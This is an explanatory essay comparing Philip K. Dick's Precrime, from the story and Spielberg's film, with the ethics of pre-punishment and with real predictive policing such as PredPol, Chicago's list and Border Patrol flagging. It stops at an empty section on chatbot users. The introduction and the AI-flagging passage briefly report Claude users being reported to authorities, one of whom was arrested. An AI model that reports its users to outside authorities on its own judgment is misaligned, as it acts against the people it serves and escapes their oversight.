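# Pre-crime: Philip K. Dick's idea as an analogy for predictive and preventive AI surveillance

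## Precrime in Dick's story and Spielberg's film

Pre-crime is any use of coercion against people for crimes they have not yet committed. The word comes from science fiction. Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, published in *Fantastic Universe* in January 1956, describes a police agency called Precrime that arrests people based on forecasts and keeps them in a camp. The forecasts come from three "precogs", people who can see a short way into the future. Dick seems to have coined "precog" as well, in a 1954 story, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Precognition*. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film *Minority Report*, starring Tom Cruise, brought the idea to a far larger audience.

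Criminologists have since borrowed the term for laws and police methods that aim at future offences, though the legal scholar Lucia Zedner has warned about its use. Journalists usually cite the film instead, when police forecast crime from statistics (predictive policing) and lately when an AI system flags somebody as dangerous. Khan (2026), in *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?*, applied the film's title to two incidents, in Israel and South Korea, in which the authorities received a warning about a violent user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The word "precrime" appeals partly because it is contradictory, treating a crime as both yet to happen and already settled.

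### How the agency works

Commissioner John Anderton worked out the theory of Precrime thirty years before the story opens. In the first chapter he shows his new assistant, Ed Witwer, around the premises. The precogs, Donna, Mike and Jerry, sit in high-backed chairs, held still by metal bands. Dick attributes their severe mental disabilities to their talent, which has grown at the expense of everything else in the mind. They babble all day and understand nothing of what they foresee. Computers compare and reassemble the syllables and turn them into punched cards, each with the names of a future offender and a victim. The precogs see a week or two ahead at most. Much of what they see has nothing to do with crime, and Precrime trades this information with other government departments, which have their own precogs.

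Anderton hands a packet of cards to a subordinate, Wally Page, and tells him to use his own judgment about which ones matter. Most concern theft, tax evasion, assault or extortion. Murder is rare because would-be killers know the police will get to them first. No judge is involved between the card and the arrest. When Anderton himself is accused, a radio bulletin declares that he is a potential murderer and has therefore lost his right to freedom. Suspects usually go to a detention camp about a week before they would have acted, and thousands have already gone. Anderton admits that his agency detains people who have broken no law, and that "in a sense, they are innocent".

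The precogs seldom agree completely, so the agency settles disagreements with a rule borrowed from computing, which another radio bulletin explains. An operator checks a computer by giving the same data to a second one. If the two answers differ, he cannot tell which is wrong, so he brings in a third computer and accepts the answer that two of them share. The minority report is the prediction of the precog who disagrees with the other two, and it usually differs only in some detail of time or place.

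The rule is statistically sound if the computers are independent of one another and are all solving the same problem. If each then errs one time in ten, two or more of the three will be wrong together in only 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028), and they would outvote a correct answer only if they made the same mistake, which is rarer still. The precogs, however, are not independent of one another and are not all solving the same problem.

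Felonies have fallen by 99.8 per cent under Precrime, and the last murder was five years ago, when the killer slipped past the arrest teams. But these figures would look just as good if the camp were full of people who would never have hurt anyone. Such people are false positives, meaning they were flagged as dangerous but would not have committed a crime. Precrime cannot identify them, because once the police arrest someone, nobody can see whether the forecast was right. The murder five years ago is the best evidence in the agency's favour, because the police knew the name, the place and the exact moment but failed to stop it, and it happened as forecast.

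### The three reports on Anderton

While Witwer is still looking around, the machine produces a card with Anderton's name on it. According to the card, he will kill Leopold Kaplan, a man he has never heard of, within the week. Anderton assumes that Witwer planted the card to get his job, and he runs. Once he realizes that a majority report implies a dissenting one, he slips back into the building and copies Jerry's tape. Later he plays the other two. The precogs turn out to have been looking at slightly different stretches of time. Jerry's vision included Anderton's knowledge of Donna's forecast, and Mike's included his knowledge of Jerry's.

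In Donna's report, which came first, nobody has told Anderton of any forecast. Kaplan, a retired general, has him kidnapped on the drive home and tells him to disband Precrime or face the Army. The Senate will not back the police and votes for a return to military law. Anderton gathers some loyal officers and shoots Kaplan, but the coup succeeds.

In Jerry's report, the second of the three, Anderton has learned of the forecast that he will commit a murder. He decides not to because he would lose his position and his life. Knowing the forecast is enough to prevent the crime, without an arrest. This is the minority report, and it was overruled because the other two both predicted the murder.

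Mike's report, the third, predicts what Anderton will do once he knows the second report as well as the first. Anderton realizes that if he, the commissioner of Precrime, stays free and kills nobody, Kaplan and the Army can use him as proof that the agency locks up innocent men. So he changes his mind again and kills Kaplan, this time to save Precrime.

Anderton knows of Kaplan's plot in both the first report and the third. In the third, he also knows of the forecasts themselves, above all the one that clears him. The two reports describe different situations and motives, and agree only that Anderton kills Kaplan. The computers matched the reports on that outcome and printed a card. Anderton calls the resulting majority an illusion, and by his own reckoning Donna and Jerry were both wrong and only Mike was right. The vote gave the correct answer by luck.

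The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", and the SF Encyclopedia reads Dick's story as an exploration of it. A prediction can prevent the event or help bring it about. In Jerry's report, Anderton hears that he will kill and therefore does not. The actual killing is closer to a self-fulfilling prediction, because without the card Anderton would have had no published prediction to confirm.

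The third report, Mike's, stays correct when the first two did not because Anderton still thinks its reasons are good after he has heard them, and so he goes through with it. He listens to the tape before he sets out to find Kaplan, so he could have defied it as he meant to defy the card. His own explanation, that no fourth report came later to overturn the third, therefore cannot be quite right. In general, a forecast can stay accurate after its subject sees it only if the subject still wants to do what it describes. Mathematicians would call this a fixed point.

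Anderton falls back on the defence that none of this is a problem for Precrime so long as its suspects never see their cards. His wife Lisa, also a police official, wonders whether many of the people in the camp are like him, and whether they would all have drawn back had someone told them the truth. He replies that the risk would have been too great. Her question differs slightly from the ordinary worry about false positives. A forecast like Donna's may be accurate about what a person would do if nobody spoke to him, but the arrest would still be needless if a warning would have stopped him, and the agency seems never to have tried one in thirty years.

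### The Army's copy of the cards

Precrime has an outside check on corruption. Army headquarters receives a duplicate of every card, so a policeman who takes a bribe to suppress one will soon have to explain himself. This is why Anderton thinks he has only a day's start when he pockets his own card. The duplicates don't protect against a mistaken forecast, because each card gives only the majority's conclusion and the dissenting tape stays in the police building among the rejected data.

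The other weakness is who does the checking. Before the peace, the Army ran both the war and the police, and officers like Kaplan lost their power when the country demilitarised. Kaplan learns from the duplicate card that the head of Precrime is predicted to commit murder, and he sees a chance to regain that power. His men seize Anderton and pretend to return him to the police. Then they stage a road accident, "rescue" him, and give him money, false papers and a hint about minority reports. Kaplan needs him free but harmless. He also obtains transcripts of all three reports, on the pretext that he wants them for his own safety.

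It is a very good trap. If the police lock Anderton up, Kaplan will live, and he can use Jerry's report to argue that he would have lived anyway. If they leave Anderton free and he does nothing, Kaplan's survival will show the same thing. At a mass rally, Kaplan tells the crowd that valid knowledge of the future is impossible because a forecast becomes invalid as soon as anyone learns it, and that there would have been no crimes even if the police had arrested no one.

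That claim goes much too far. A forecast changes what a suspect does only if he learns of it, and the men in the camp had not seen theirs. The killer five years earlier committed his murder while the police were already after him. But Anderton's defence goes too far in the other direction when he insists that his case was unique because only he had access to the data. He did have unique access, but that shows only that nobody knows what the others would have done with the same information.

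Kaplan turns from Jerry's report to the two that make up the majority and begins to read, but he breaks off and runs, and Anderton shoots him in front of the crowd. The public sees the published forecast come true. But it came true because Anderton, who founded the agency, decided to fulfil it, so it is worthless as evidence that the agency's other forecasts were right.

### What Spielberg changed

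The film moves the agency to Washington in 2054, where it is a six-year-old pilot programme about to go national. Its precogs foresee only murder, and they see it in images that officers must sort and interpret in time to prevent it. Judges watch by video link and approve each arrest as a formality, with the accused absent. Prisoners are kept in an induced coma. Anderton, who in the story is old and mainly afraid of losing his job, is a younger man whose son was abducted. He did not create the agency in this version. Its director, Lamar Burgess, who has no counterpart in the story, helped create it.

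Burgess exploited a flaw in how people handled the precogs' visions. The mother of Agatha, the most gifted precog, wanted her daughter back, and without Agatha there would be no Precrime. Burgess hired a man to kill the mother and let the police prevent it. Then he killed her himself in the same way. The precogs foresaw the second murder correctly, but the technicians knew that precogs sometimes replay an old vision, so they took the new one for an "echo" and deleted it.

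When Anderton starts asking about the case, Burgess arranges for him to meet Leo Crow, who pretends to be the abductor of Anderton's son, and the precogs foresee Anderton killing Crow. Anderton looks for his minority report but finds nothing. In the film, the agency destroys such reports to protect its reputation for infallibility, whereas Dick's agency keeps the tapes and discusses the voting rule on the radio. As the SF Encyclopedia's *Minority Report* entry points out, the film drops the three-report puzzle as too complicated, and its Anderton has no minority report. He stands over Crow with a gun, knowing what the precogs saw, and tries to arrest him, but Crow brings about his own death in a scene that looks much like the vision.

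Early in the film, Anderton defends his work by rolling a ball off a table. Witwer catches it, and Anderton says that it was going to fall even though Witwer caught it. This is probably the best short argument for Precrime in either version, and it answers the objection that a crime that never happens cannot have been real. The argument fails in Crow's hotel room, where Anderton knows he is predicted to kill Crow and decides not to, because a ball cannot learn of a prediction and change course.

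Burgess ends up in the same position as Anderton in Dick's story. The precogs announce that he will murder Anderton. If he does, he vindicates the programme and goes to prison. If he does not, he shows that the precogs can be wrong. Burgess shoots himself. The authorities close Precrime, pardon and release the prisoners, and send the precogs to live quietly in the country.

Dick's ending is nearly the opposite of the film's. Earlier in the story, Anderton tells his wife, Lisa, that a system which survives only by imprisoning innocent people "deserves to be destroyed". By the end he has killed a man to preserve it. He and Lisa go into exile on a colony planet, Witwer takes over the agency, and the prisoners stay in the camp. According to the Encyclopedia, the film reverses the story's moral, which is that Precrime errs only in the very rare case of a suspect who can see the reports, and that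 the agency matters more than the man. Anderton certainly believes this, and his view has some force because the alternative in the story is military rule. It is harder to say whether Dick agrees with him. Only Anderton, who built the system, vouches for the other forecasts, and nobody in the story goes back to the camp to ask Lisa's question.

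## The case for and against acting before a crime

Lucia Zedner did much to make "pre-crime" a common term in criminology. Traditionally, the police and courts treat a crime as a wrong and respond after somebody has committed it. In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?*, Zedner (2007) argued that a society was emerging in which the authorities treat crime as a risk and try to prevent it. This outlook, she wrote, is concerned with what "has not yet occurred and may never do so". She admitted that the contrast between the two approaches was too simple.

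By 2010 Zedner had misgivings about the word "pre-crime". She argued in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* that calling something a crime before it happens is a logical mistake and makes coercive laws look more ordinary than they are. She credited Dick with seeing this and quoted the conversation in which Anderton admits that his prisoners are "in a sense" innocent. When Witwer insists that they surely will break the law, Anderton replies that the police get to them first, which makes the crime "absolute metaphysics". Dick's minority report also leaves another future possible, but Zedner objected that people who had borrowed his word talked as if the future were settled.

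Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, offers a way around the logical mistake. If the police prevent the murder, the precogs must have seen what would happen if nobody intervened, rather than the actual future. Greene calls this a "counterfactual murder". Such a forecast isn't contradictory, and a detective makes one whenever he follows an armed man to the home of the man's ex-wife. But it doesn't solve Anderton's problem, because his prisoners are then in the camp for something they would have done but never did.

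Critics of pre-crime tend to conflate three objections. The first is that the prisoner does not deserve punishment, because he has done no wrong. The second is that he has lost his chance to choose rightly. The third is that by detaining him, the police prevent the event that could have shown the forecast to be mistaken. It helps to ask whether each objection would still hold if the predictor were perfect.

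### Desert

The philosopher Christopher New defended pre-punishment in 1992 with a story about a speeding fine. Algy tells Ben, a traffic policeman, that he will break the speed limit at 10.31 the next morning on a remote Alaskan road, which the police cannot reach in time. Algy will pay if Ben fines him today, but will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes a ticket dated the next day and cashes Algy's cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as promised. New thinks this may well be acceptable. He suggests that "it may be only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" that rule out punishing people before they offend, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025).

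According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012), he reasons that punishment balances a wrong and can come before or after it, just as a customer may pay for a television before or after delivery. Courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, and Ben's evidence that Algy will commit the crime tomorrow meets the same standard. On this view, punishing Algy would be unjust if he were never going to commit the crime, but not merely because he hasn't committed it yet.

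In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman considers a harder version of the case, in which Ben jails Algy for a night against his will, and still finds no decisive objection. He argues that people can deserve things because of what they are about to do. For example, a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission deserves praise before he sets out, but if he backs out at the last minute, many would say he never deserved it.

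A perfect predictor therefore weakens the desert objection a good deal if the crime still happens. But Precrime's punishment stops the crime, so there is no wrong to balance, and New accepted that his defence does not cover such cases. Kaiserman goes further and denies that preventive detention is punishment at all, because there is no crime to punish. Unlike the man Ben fines, who goes on to speed, the thousands Precrime locks up never commit the predicted crimes, and better precogs would not change that.

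Precrime's defenders have a better argument in the law of attempts. The Model Penal Code, from which many American states borrow, allows a conviction for attempted murder if someone intends to kill and takes a "substantial step" towards it, such as lying in wait, so the police may arrest him before he has hurt anyone. As Greene explains, the court could be punishing the intention and the step, or it could be punishing what he would have done and treating the step as evidence. The Code gives some support to the second reading because it generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime and acquits someone who completely and voluntarily gives up his plan. If that reading fits even some convictions, courts already punish people for murders they would have committed but didn't.

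The film opens with an arrest that would be lawful on either reading. Howard Marks is about to stab his wife with scissors when Anderton seizes him for "future murder", and an ordinary court could probably convict Marks of attempted murder. Anderton's own case in the story is very different, because when his card appears he has taken no step towards murder, intends nothing and has never heard of the victim. Statman's *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (1997) argues that New's reasoning would also allow punishment before any intention has formed, for bad character alone. That seems a good reason to prefer the reading on which courts punish only what the accused has done.

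### Agency

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994. He granted that pre-punishment might be useful, but objected that until the offence takes place, the person still has a "window of moral opportunity", as Kaiserman quotes him, to decide against it. Punishing the person during that time, he argued, treats them as if they had already chosen, and so denies them the respect due to a moral agent. He did not base this objection on doubts about the forecast.

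New answered that respect for Algy might equally mean taking him at his word. If Ben knows that Algy won't change his mind, waiting to see whether he does is "no more than an empty gesture". New also drew a parallel with reward. If Japan had honoured its kamikaze pilots before they took off, the timing would not have been incoherent, whatever one thinks of the missions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) judges New's argument about respect to be at least as strong as the objection it answers, but is less sure of the parallel, because people usually demand stronger grounds for harming someone than for rewarding him.

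Smilansky's objection has more force against Precrime than against the case he wrote it for. Algy pays his fine and goes home, so although Ben has prejudged him, he can still choose not to speed. A man in the camp no longer has the choice to refrain from his crime, and if Lisa's suspicion was right, a warning might have been enough to stop him. The Model Penal Code's rule on abandoned attempts leaves a man time to change his mind even after he has followed his victim with a gun.

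Kaiserman argues that even perfect prediction would not remove a person's chance to choose, because a choice can be free even when others foresee it. He knows that a fair-weather cyclist will ride to work tomorrow because the forecast is good, but she is still free to decide. The agency objection therefore applies even if the predictor is perfect, though someone still has to weigh it against the victim's life.

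### Evidence

The evidence objection depends entirely on the possibility that the predictor is wrong. If everyone knew it was perfect, there would be nothing to check. But they could learn that only by waiting to see whether many of the forecast crimes happened, which Precrime never does.

Predictions of crime are sometimes wrong, and the rarer the crime, the more this matters. *Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They're Committed?*, a book extract by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier published in Popular Science, describes an American government project that tried to identify terrorists from their vital signs and body language. The Department of Homeland Security put its accuracy at 70 per cent. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier find this figure unclear, because the test subjects may have only been pretending to be terrorists. Suppose it means that the system judges seven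 people in ten correctly, whether or not they are terrorists. Among a million travellers, ten of them terrorists, it would flag seven of the ten and about 300,000 other people. If the police detained everyone it flagged, there would probably be fewer attacks, and the system would seem to have worked even though almost none of those detained were terrorists.

The criminologists Jude McCulloch and Sharon Pickering raise a similar difficulty about counter-terrorism in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Future threat*. They write that there is almost no data on whether the laws prevent attacks, and that the existing research suggests some measures fail and others backfire. Meanwhile, arrests and prosecutions are treated as proof of the danger in place of actual attacks. Mistakes occasionally come to light. In *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, McCulloch and Pickering (2009) describe an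 innocent man whom the Australian police detained for an extended period. The charges came to nothing, and the prime minister, John Howard, defended the police by saying "it's better to be safe than sorry".

### What perfect prediction would do to deterrence

Even a perfect predictor would lock up many people whom the threat of ordinary punishment would have deterred. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene (2021) imagines a company that lets its employees into the vault every Friday to collect their own pay. On Monday it forecasts who would steal and fires them. Employees who remain on Friday know they were not forecast to steal, so they have nothing to fear from taking extra money. The forecasters can foresee this, so they will have fired those employees on Monday.

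Greene uses the term "grudgingly compliant" for people who obey the law only because of the threat of punishment. A legal system that relied entirely on pre-punishment would imprison them along with determined criminals, and its forecasts would all be correct.

The problem is smaller if the police are also good at catching people after a crime. Suppose police use forecasts to catch 80 per cent of would-be thieves beforehand, and detectives catch 10 per cent of the rest afterwards. The system then punishes 82 per cent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) of those who would steal at a 10 per cent risk, many of whom a higher risk would have deterred. If forecasts catch 10 per cent and detectives catch 80 per cent of the rest, the system still punishes 82 per cent, but only of those who would steal at an 80 per cent risk. A murderer whom Precrime fails to stop still faces consequences, as Anderton's exile shows,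 so Greene is not quite right to treat Precrime as a pure case of pre-punishment. Greene suggests making forecasts count only after a person has taken a substantial step towards the crime, such as buying a gun. Someone who fears prison could then avoid it by not taking that step.

### The case for acting early

The criminal law has long punished some conduct before the intended harm occurs, including attempts and conspiracy, which requires an agreement on a specific plan. Newer laws apply at an even earlier stage. In *Lodhi v Regina* (2006), which McCulloch and Pickering discuss, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal found that Australia's Parliament had meant to create terrorism offences for people who had not yet decided exactly what they would do. Zedner's 2010 article describes a British offence of preparing for terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.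 Buying a map or a railway timetable is enough if the buyer has the necessary intent. By then, Britain also had a range of preventive orders, including control orders, which restricted a person's movements and contacts without requiring a conviction.

Governments justified acting so early mainly by the number of people who might die. Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, defended detention without trial at Guantánamo Bay by saying that if terrorists commit the crime, "thousands of innocent people die". After the bombings of July 2005, London's anti-terrorist police argued that they could no longer wait until the last moment, because attacks might come without warning or involve suicide or weapons of mass destruction. This argument is serious because a free society normally leaves people alone and punishes those who abuse their freedom, but it cannot punish a suicide bomber,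 and no sentence would make up for a thousand deaths. McCulloch and Wilson's book *Pre-crime* also treats terrorism as the main rationale for such measures, and follows their spread into other areas.

McCulloch and Pickering agree that preventing mass-casualty attacks should come first, but they object to the assumption that pre-emption achieves this. They distinguish prevention, which is an outcome, from pre-emption, a strategy that may or may not produce it. The distinction is sound, and it means that the scale of the feared attack cannot by itself justify any particular law. But it does not show that the laws fail. Large attacks are so rare that even an effective law might barely change the statistics.

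Prevention also doesn't have to be punishment. Doctors quarantine people with dangerous infections, and nobody thinks the patients deserve it. A defender of Precrime could say the same of its detention camp, which would weaken most of the objection that the prisoners don't deserve to be there. But a quarantine ends when the danger has passed, while Precrime holds its prisoners beyond the two weeks that its forecasts could justify. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier suspect that it is hard to keep prevention from becoming punishment, because a person whom the police merely stop may try again with impunity. That is true of someone who has done nothing yet, but the police can charge him with an attempt if he has taken a substantial step toward the crime.

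### From a warning to detention

How much each objection weighs depends on what the authorities do with a forecast. In rough order of severity, they can do the following:

1. Warn the person. Nobody punishes him, and he has a better chance of choosing well than he had before. If the forecast was wrong, he has suffered some embarrassment.

2. Send someone to see him. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier give the example of a social worker who visits a teenager because he seems likely to shoplift. He may feel stigmatised, so the evidence behind the forecast begins to matter.

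3. Watch him. This costs him his privacy, and the police need better evidence for it. But if they watch in secret they also test the forecast, because he remains free to prove it wrong.

4. Stop the act. An officer takes the scissors out of the husband's hand. The agency objection starts here, though only faintly, as the man has had almost all the time there was to change his mind.

5. Restrict where he goes and whom he meets. Now the agency objection applies in earnest, because the order rules out innocent choices along with guilty ones. So does the evidence objection, since a quiet year under such an order proves very little.

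6. Prosecute him for an attempt or for preparation. A conviction carries blame, so this is where desert comes in. The objection is weak if he was lying in wait with a gun and much stronger if he had bought a map.

7. Detain him on the forecast alone. The agency and evidence objections are at their strongest here. The desert objection applies as well if the state treats him as a criminal or keeps him after the danger has passed, and Precrime does both.

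## Police forecasts and AI flagging compared with Precrime

Most of the systems that journalists compare with Precrime are used for much less than detaining people on a forecast. Some only list streets for patrol cars to visit. Others identify people, whom officers then visit at home or pull over. In 2026, Anthropic reported several Claude users to the authorities, and at least one of them was arrested.

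### Forecasting places

PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021, borrows a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. Burglars often come back to a street where they have done well, so one burglary raises the risk of another nearby for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres across and estimate the crime rate in each at time t:

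λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's ordinary rate, estimated from a year of crime reports. The sum raises that rate for each earlier crime in the square, at times tᵢ. On average each crime sets off θ more, and ω determines how fast the extra risk fades. The program needs only the type, place and time of past crimes. It maps the twenty squares with the highest rates, and officers visit them when they have time to spare.

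Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, used to answer the comparison with *Minority Report* by pointing out that the film is about who will commit a crime, while his software forecasts only where and when. Futurism still ran Al-Sibai's article, *Study Finds That Police “Crime Predicting” AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes*, under the label "Minority Report". Brantingham was largely right. Forecasts about places don't single out anyone for punishment, so the objections from desert and agency hardly arise. However, people who live in the forecast areas encounter more police, and some of those encounters go badly.

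A German company named its burglary forecasting software Precobs, short for "Pre Crime Observation System" and one letter away from Dick's "precogs". Precobs also forecasts where burglaries are likely, based on the same idea that burglars return. The criminologist Dominik Gerstner evaluated a trial in Baden-Württemberg and found that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate and hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

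In the first of two tests of their model, Mohler and colleagues counted crimes inside predicted squares without showing the squares to officers, so that patrols could not affect the result. In Maidstone, in Kent, England, 9.8 per cent of crimes fell inside the model's squares and 6.8 per cent inside those chosen by a police analyst. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the figures were 4.7 and 2.1 per cent, and random squares would have caught about 1 per cent.

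The second test measured whether the forecasts helped the police prevent crime. On each of 510 test days across three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the program's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and did not know there were two kinds. With the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol inside the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a fall of 7.4 per cent.

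The 7.4 per cent figure compares the program with no patrol in the squares at all, not with the analysts. The estimated effects were 0.98 crimes per 1,000 minutes for the program and 0.47 for the analysts, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51. The difference between them is smaller than its standard error (about 0.67) and could easily be due to chance. Also, nobody assigned the patrol minutes at random. Officers have more time to spare on quiet days, and this alone could make patrols look effective.

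The *Micro Places* section of CEBCP's policing research database rates the study "Very Rigorous" and "Effective". The first rating seems fair for the forecasts, but the second is generous. Two of the study's authors had founded PredPol and three more advised it, as they disclosed.

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for the software but mostly ignored it, which made a later check of its forecasts possible. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the crimes reported in the town. Officers had visited only 129 of the squares during the forecast period, by coincidence according to the department, so Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu could exclude those and check the forecasts for squares that no patrol had visited. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half of one per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.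 The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

These numbers look far worse than those from the trials, partly because they measure something else. Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast square, whereas the Plainfield figure is the share of forecast squares that had a crime. The program issued 80 forecasts a day in a town with about one relevant crime a day, so even if all 336 crimes had matched a forecast, the success rate would have been only about 1.4 per cent (336 of 23,760 forecasts). By the measure used in the trials, the program correctly forecast 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent. That is no worse than in Los Angeles, though twenty squares cover a larger share of a small town. Many victims never go to the police, so some forecasts counted as wrong may have been correct.

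Some police have doubted that such forecasts are useful. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their chief that they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a Plainfield captain as saying, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023 and announced no successor of its own. The company that hired its engineers said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

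### How patrols can confirm their own forecast

Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, examined more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts and found that they fell mostly on Black and Latino neighbourhoods and seldom on whiter ones. This alone does not show that the forecasts were wrong, because crime may have been more common in the neighbourhoods PredPol flagged. But police records may be unable to show whether it was.

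*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how a forecast can match police records without reflecting actual crime rates. Each day, an officer visits one of two districts, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes already on file, and adds any crime he finds. Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, and he finds a crime on one in ten visits to either. By chance, the file starts with 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Over the next 1,000 days, he spends about 600 in North, where he finds 60 crimes, and 400 in South, where he finds 40. The file now shows 120 and 80. A police chief who checks the forecast against the new records will find that it was exactly right, but he can't tell from them that the districts have the same amount of crime.

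Small real differences in crime between districts make this worse. If a visit to one district turns up a crime 11 per cent of the time and a visit to the other 10 per cent, the officer should spend about 52 per cent of his days in the first, but in the model he eventually spends all of them there.

Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the data on crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. In the example, the police would discard 60 per cent of the new finds in North and 40 per cent of those in South. That leaves 24 from each, as it should.

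How far this applies to PredPol depends on the crime. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly learn about from victims. In the model, reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues simulated drug use in Oakland, however, and officers tend to find drug offences where they look for them. Unlike Precrime's arrests, which leave no evidence about its forecasts, patrols that find crime this way produce plenty of evidence that agrees with the forecast, whether or not it is true.

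### Chicago's list

Chicago's police tried something closer to Precrime in 2013, with a list of people whom a computer model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The pilot version had 426 names and relied mainly on whether police had arrested a person with someone who was later murdered. Unlike the precogs' cards, the model did not distinguish likely killers from likely victims, so someone might be on the list because they were likely to be shot.

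Matt Stroud wrote about the list for The Verge in 2014 under the headline "The minority report". The police commander responsible for the technology told him that it was about saving lives. In principle, the department had a good answer to the comparison with Precrime, because officers visited some of the people on the list, warned them and offered help from social services. In Dick's story, Anderton's wife wonders about warning people, but Precrime never tries it.

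Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and Saunders and her colleagues thought some officers might have used the list to find suspects. If so, the arrests could be mistaken for proof that the list worked.

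A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. Robert McDaniel, who received a visit in 2013, later told Stroud that the police attention made his neighbours think he was an informer, and that people shot him because of it. If his account is right, even the mildest response to a forecast can do harm. Later versions of the list scored about 400,000 people. The department abandoned the list in 2019.

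### Drivers whom the Border Patrol finds suspicious

The US Border Patrol runs a much larger programme. Cameras along American roads, some hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates, and an algorithm picks out cars with unusual routes, such as a quick trip to the border region and back. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, found that federal agents then ask local police to find a reason to stop the driver, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Officers call these "wall" stops because they wall off the real reason for the stop.

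In 2025, at the Border Patrol's request, a policeman in Texas stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. A search turned up no contraband, but the policeman arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's employer, who delivers parcels to Mexico, explained that customers pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the employer estimated that he spent about $20,000 clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer.

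By 2026 the agency was also using bank data. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which pass tips to local police. An agent on one of the teams noticed activity in Kyle Olson's financial records that he associated with drug dealing, and a Montana patrolman stopped Olson over an obscured number plate. Landymore (2026), in *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions*, adds that Olson had cannabis products in the car and now faces charges of drunk or drugged driving and intent to distribute narcotics. Olson says the cannabis came from a licensed Californian farm where he worked. Even if he is telling the truth, the tip was not simply a false positive, because he did have cannabis in the car.

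Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, responds that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, within the law and under strict policies. It could also argue more strongly that these stops are hardly pre-crime, because the agents suspect the driver of smuggling something now. An officer who searches the car finds out within the hour whether they were right, so the programme could produce the evidence of accuracy that Precrime lacks.

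The agency has not published any such figures, and accounts conflict. A former agent claimed that the programme found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns mattered. A former official from another sector knew of no success based on plate patterns alone. After searching another innocent driver's car for more than an hour, a Texas deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The agency could resolve the conflict by counting stops and seizures.

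Secrecy also makes the flags hard to challenge in court. American courts generally allow a stop for a real traffic offence whatever the officer's motive. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* traces the weak protection of bank records to a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its cameras were. *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published by the privacy organisation EPIC, says the agency refuses to explain how it got the financial records. Olson learned of the tip only because prosecutors had to hand over a document in his case, so a driver who is released after a search finds nothing may never learn that there was a tip.

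### What the European Union bans

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and adds that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, a principle close to the objection from desert.

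The ban covers only forecasts about a person that rest solely on a profile. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also permits systems that combine a profile with other evidence, but it classes them as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, as do systems that governments use only for national security. A list like Chicago's might well be illegal if the police relied on nothing else. The preamble expressly allows customs officers to use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are, so part of what the Border Patrol does would probably be lawful in Europe, though its study of a particular driver's habits and bank account would be harder to defend.

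### Chatbot users and the police

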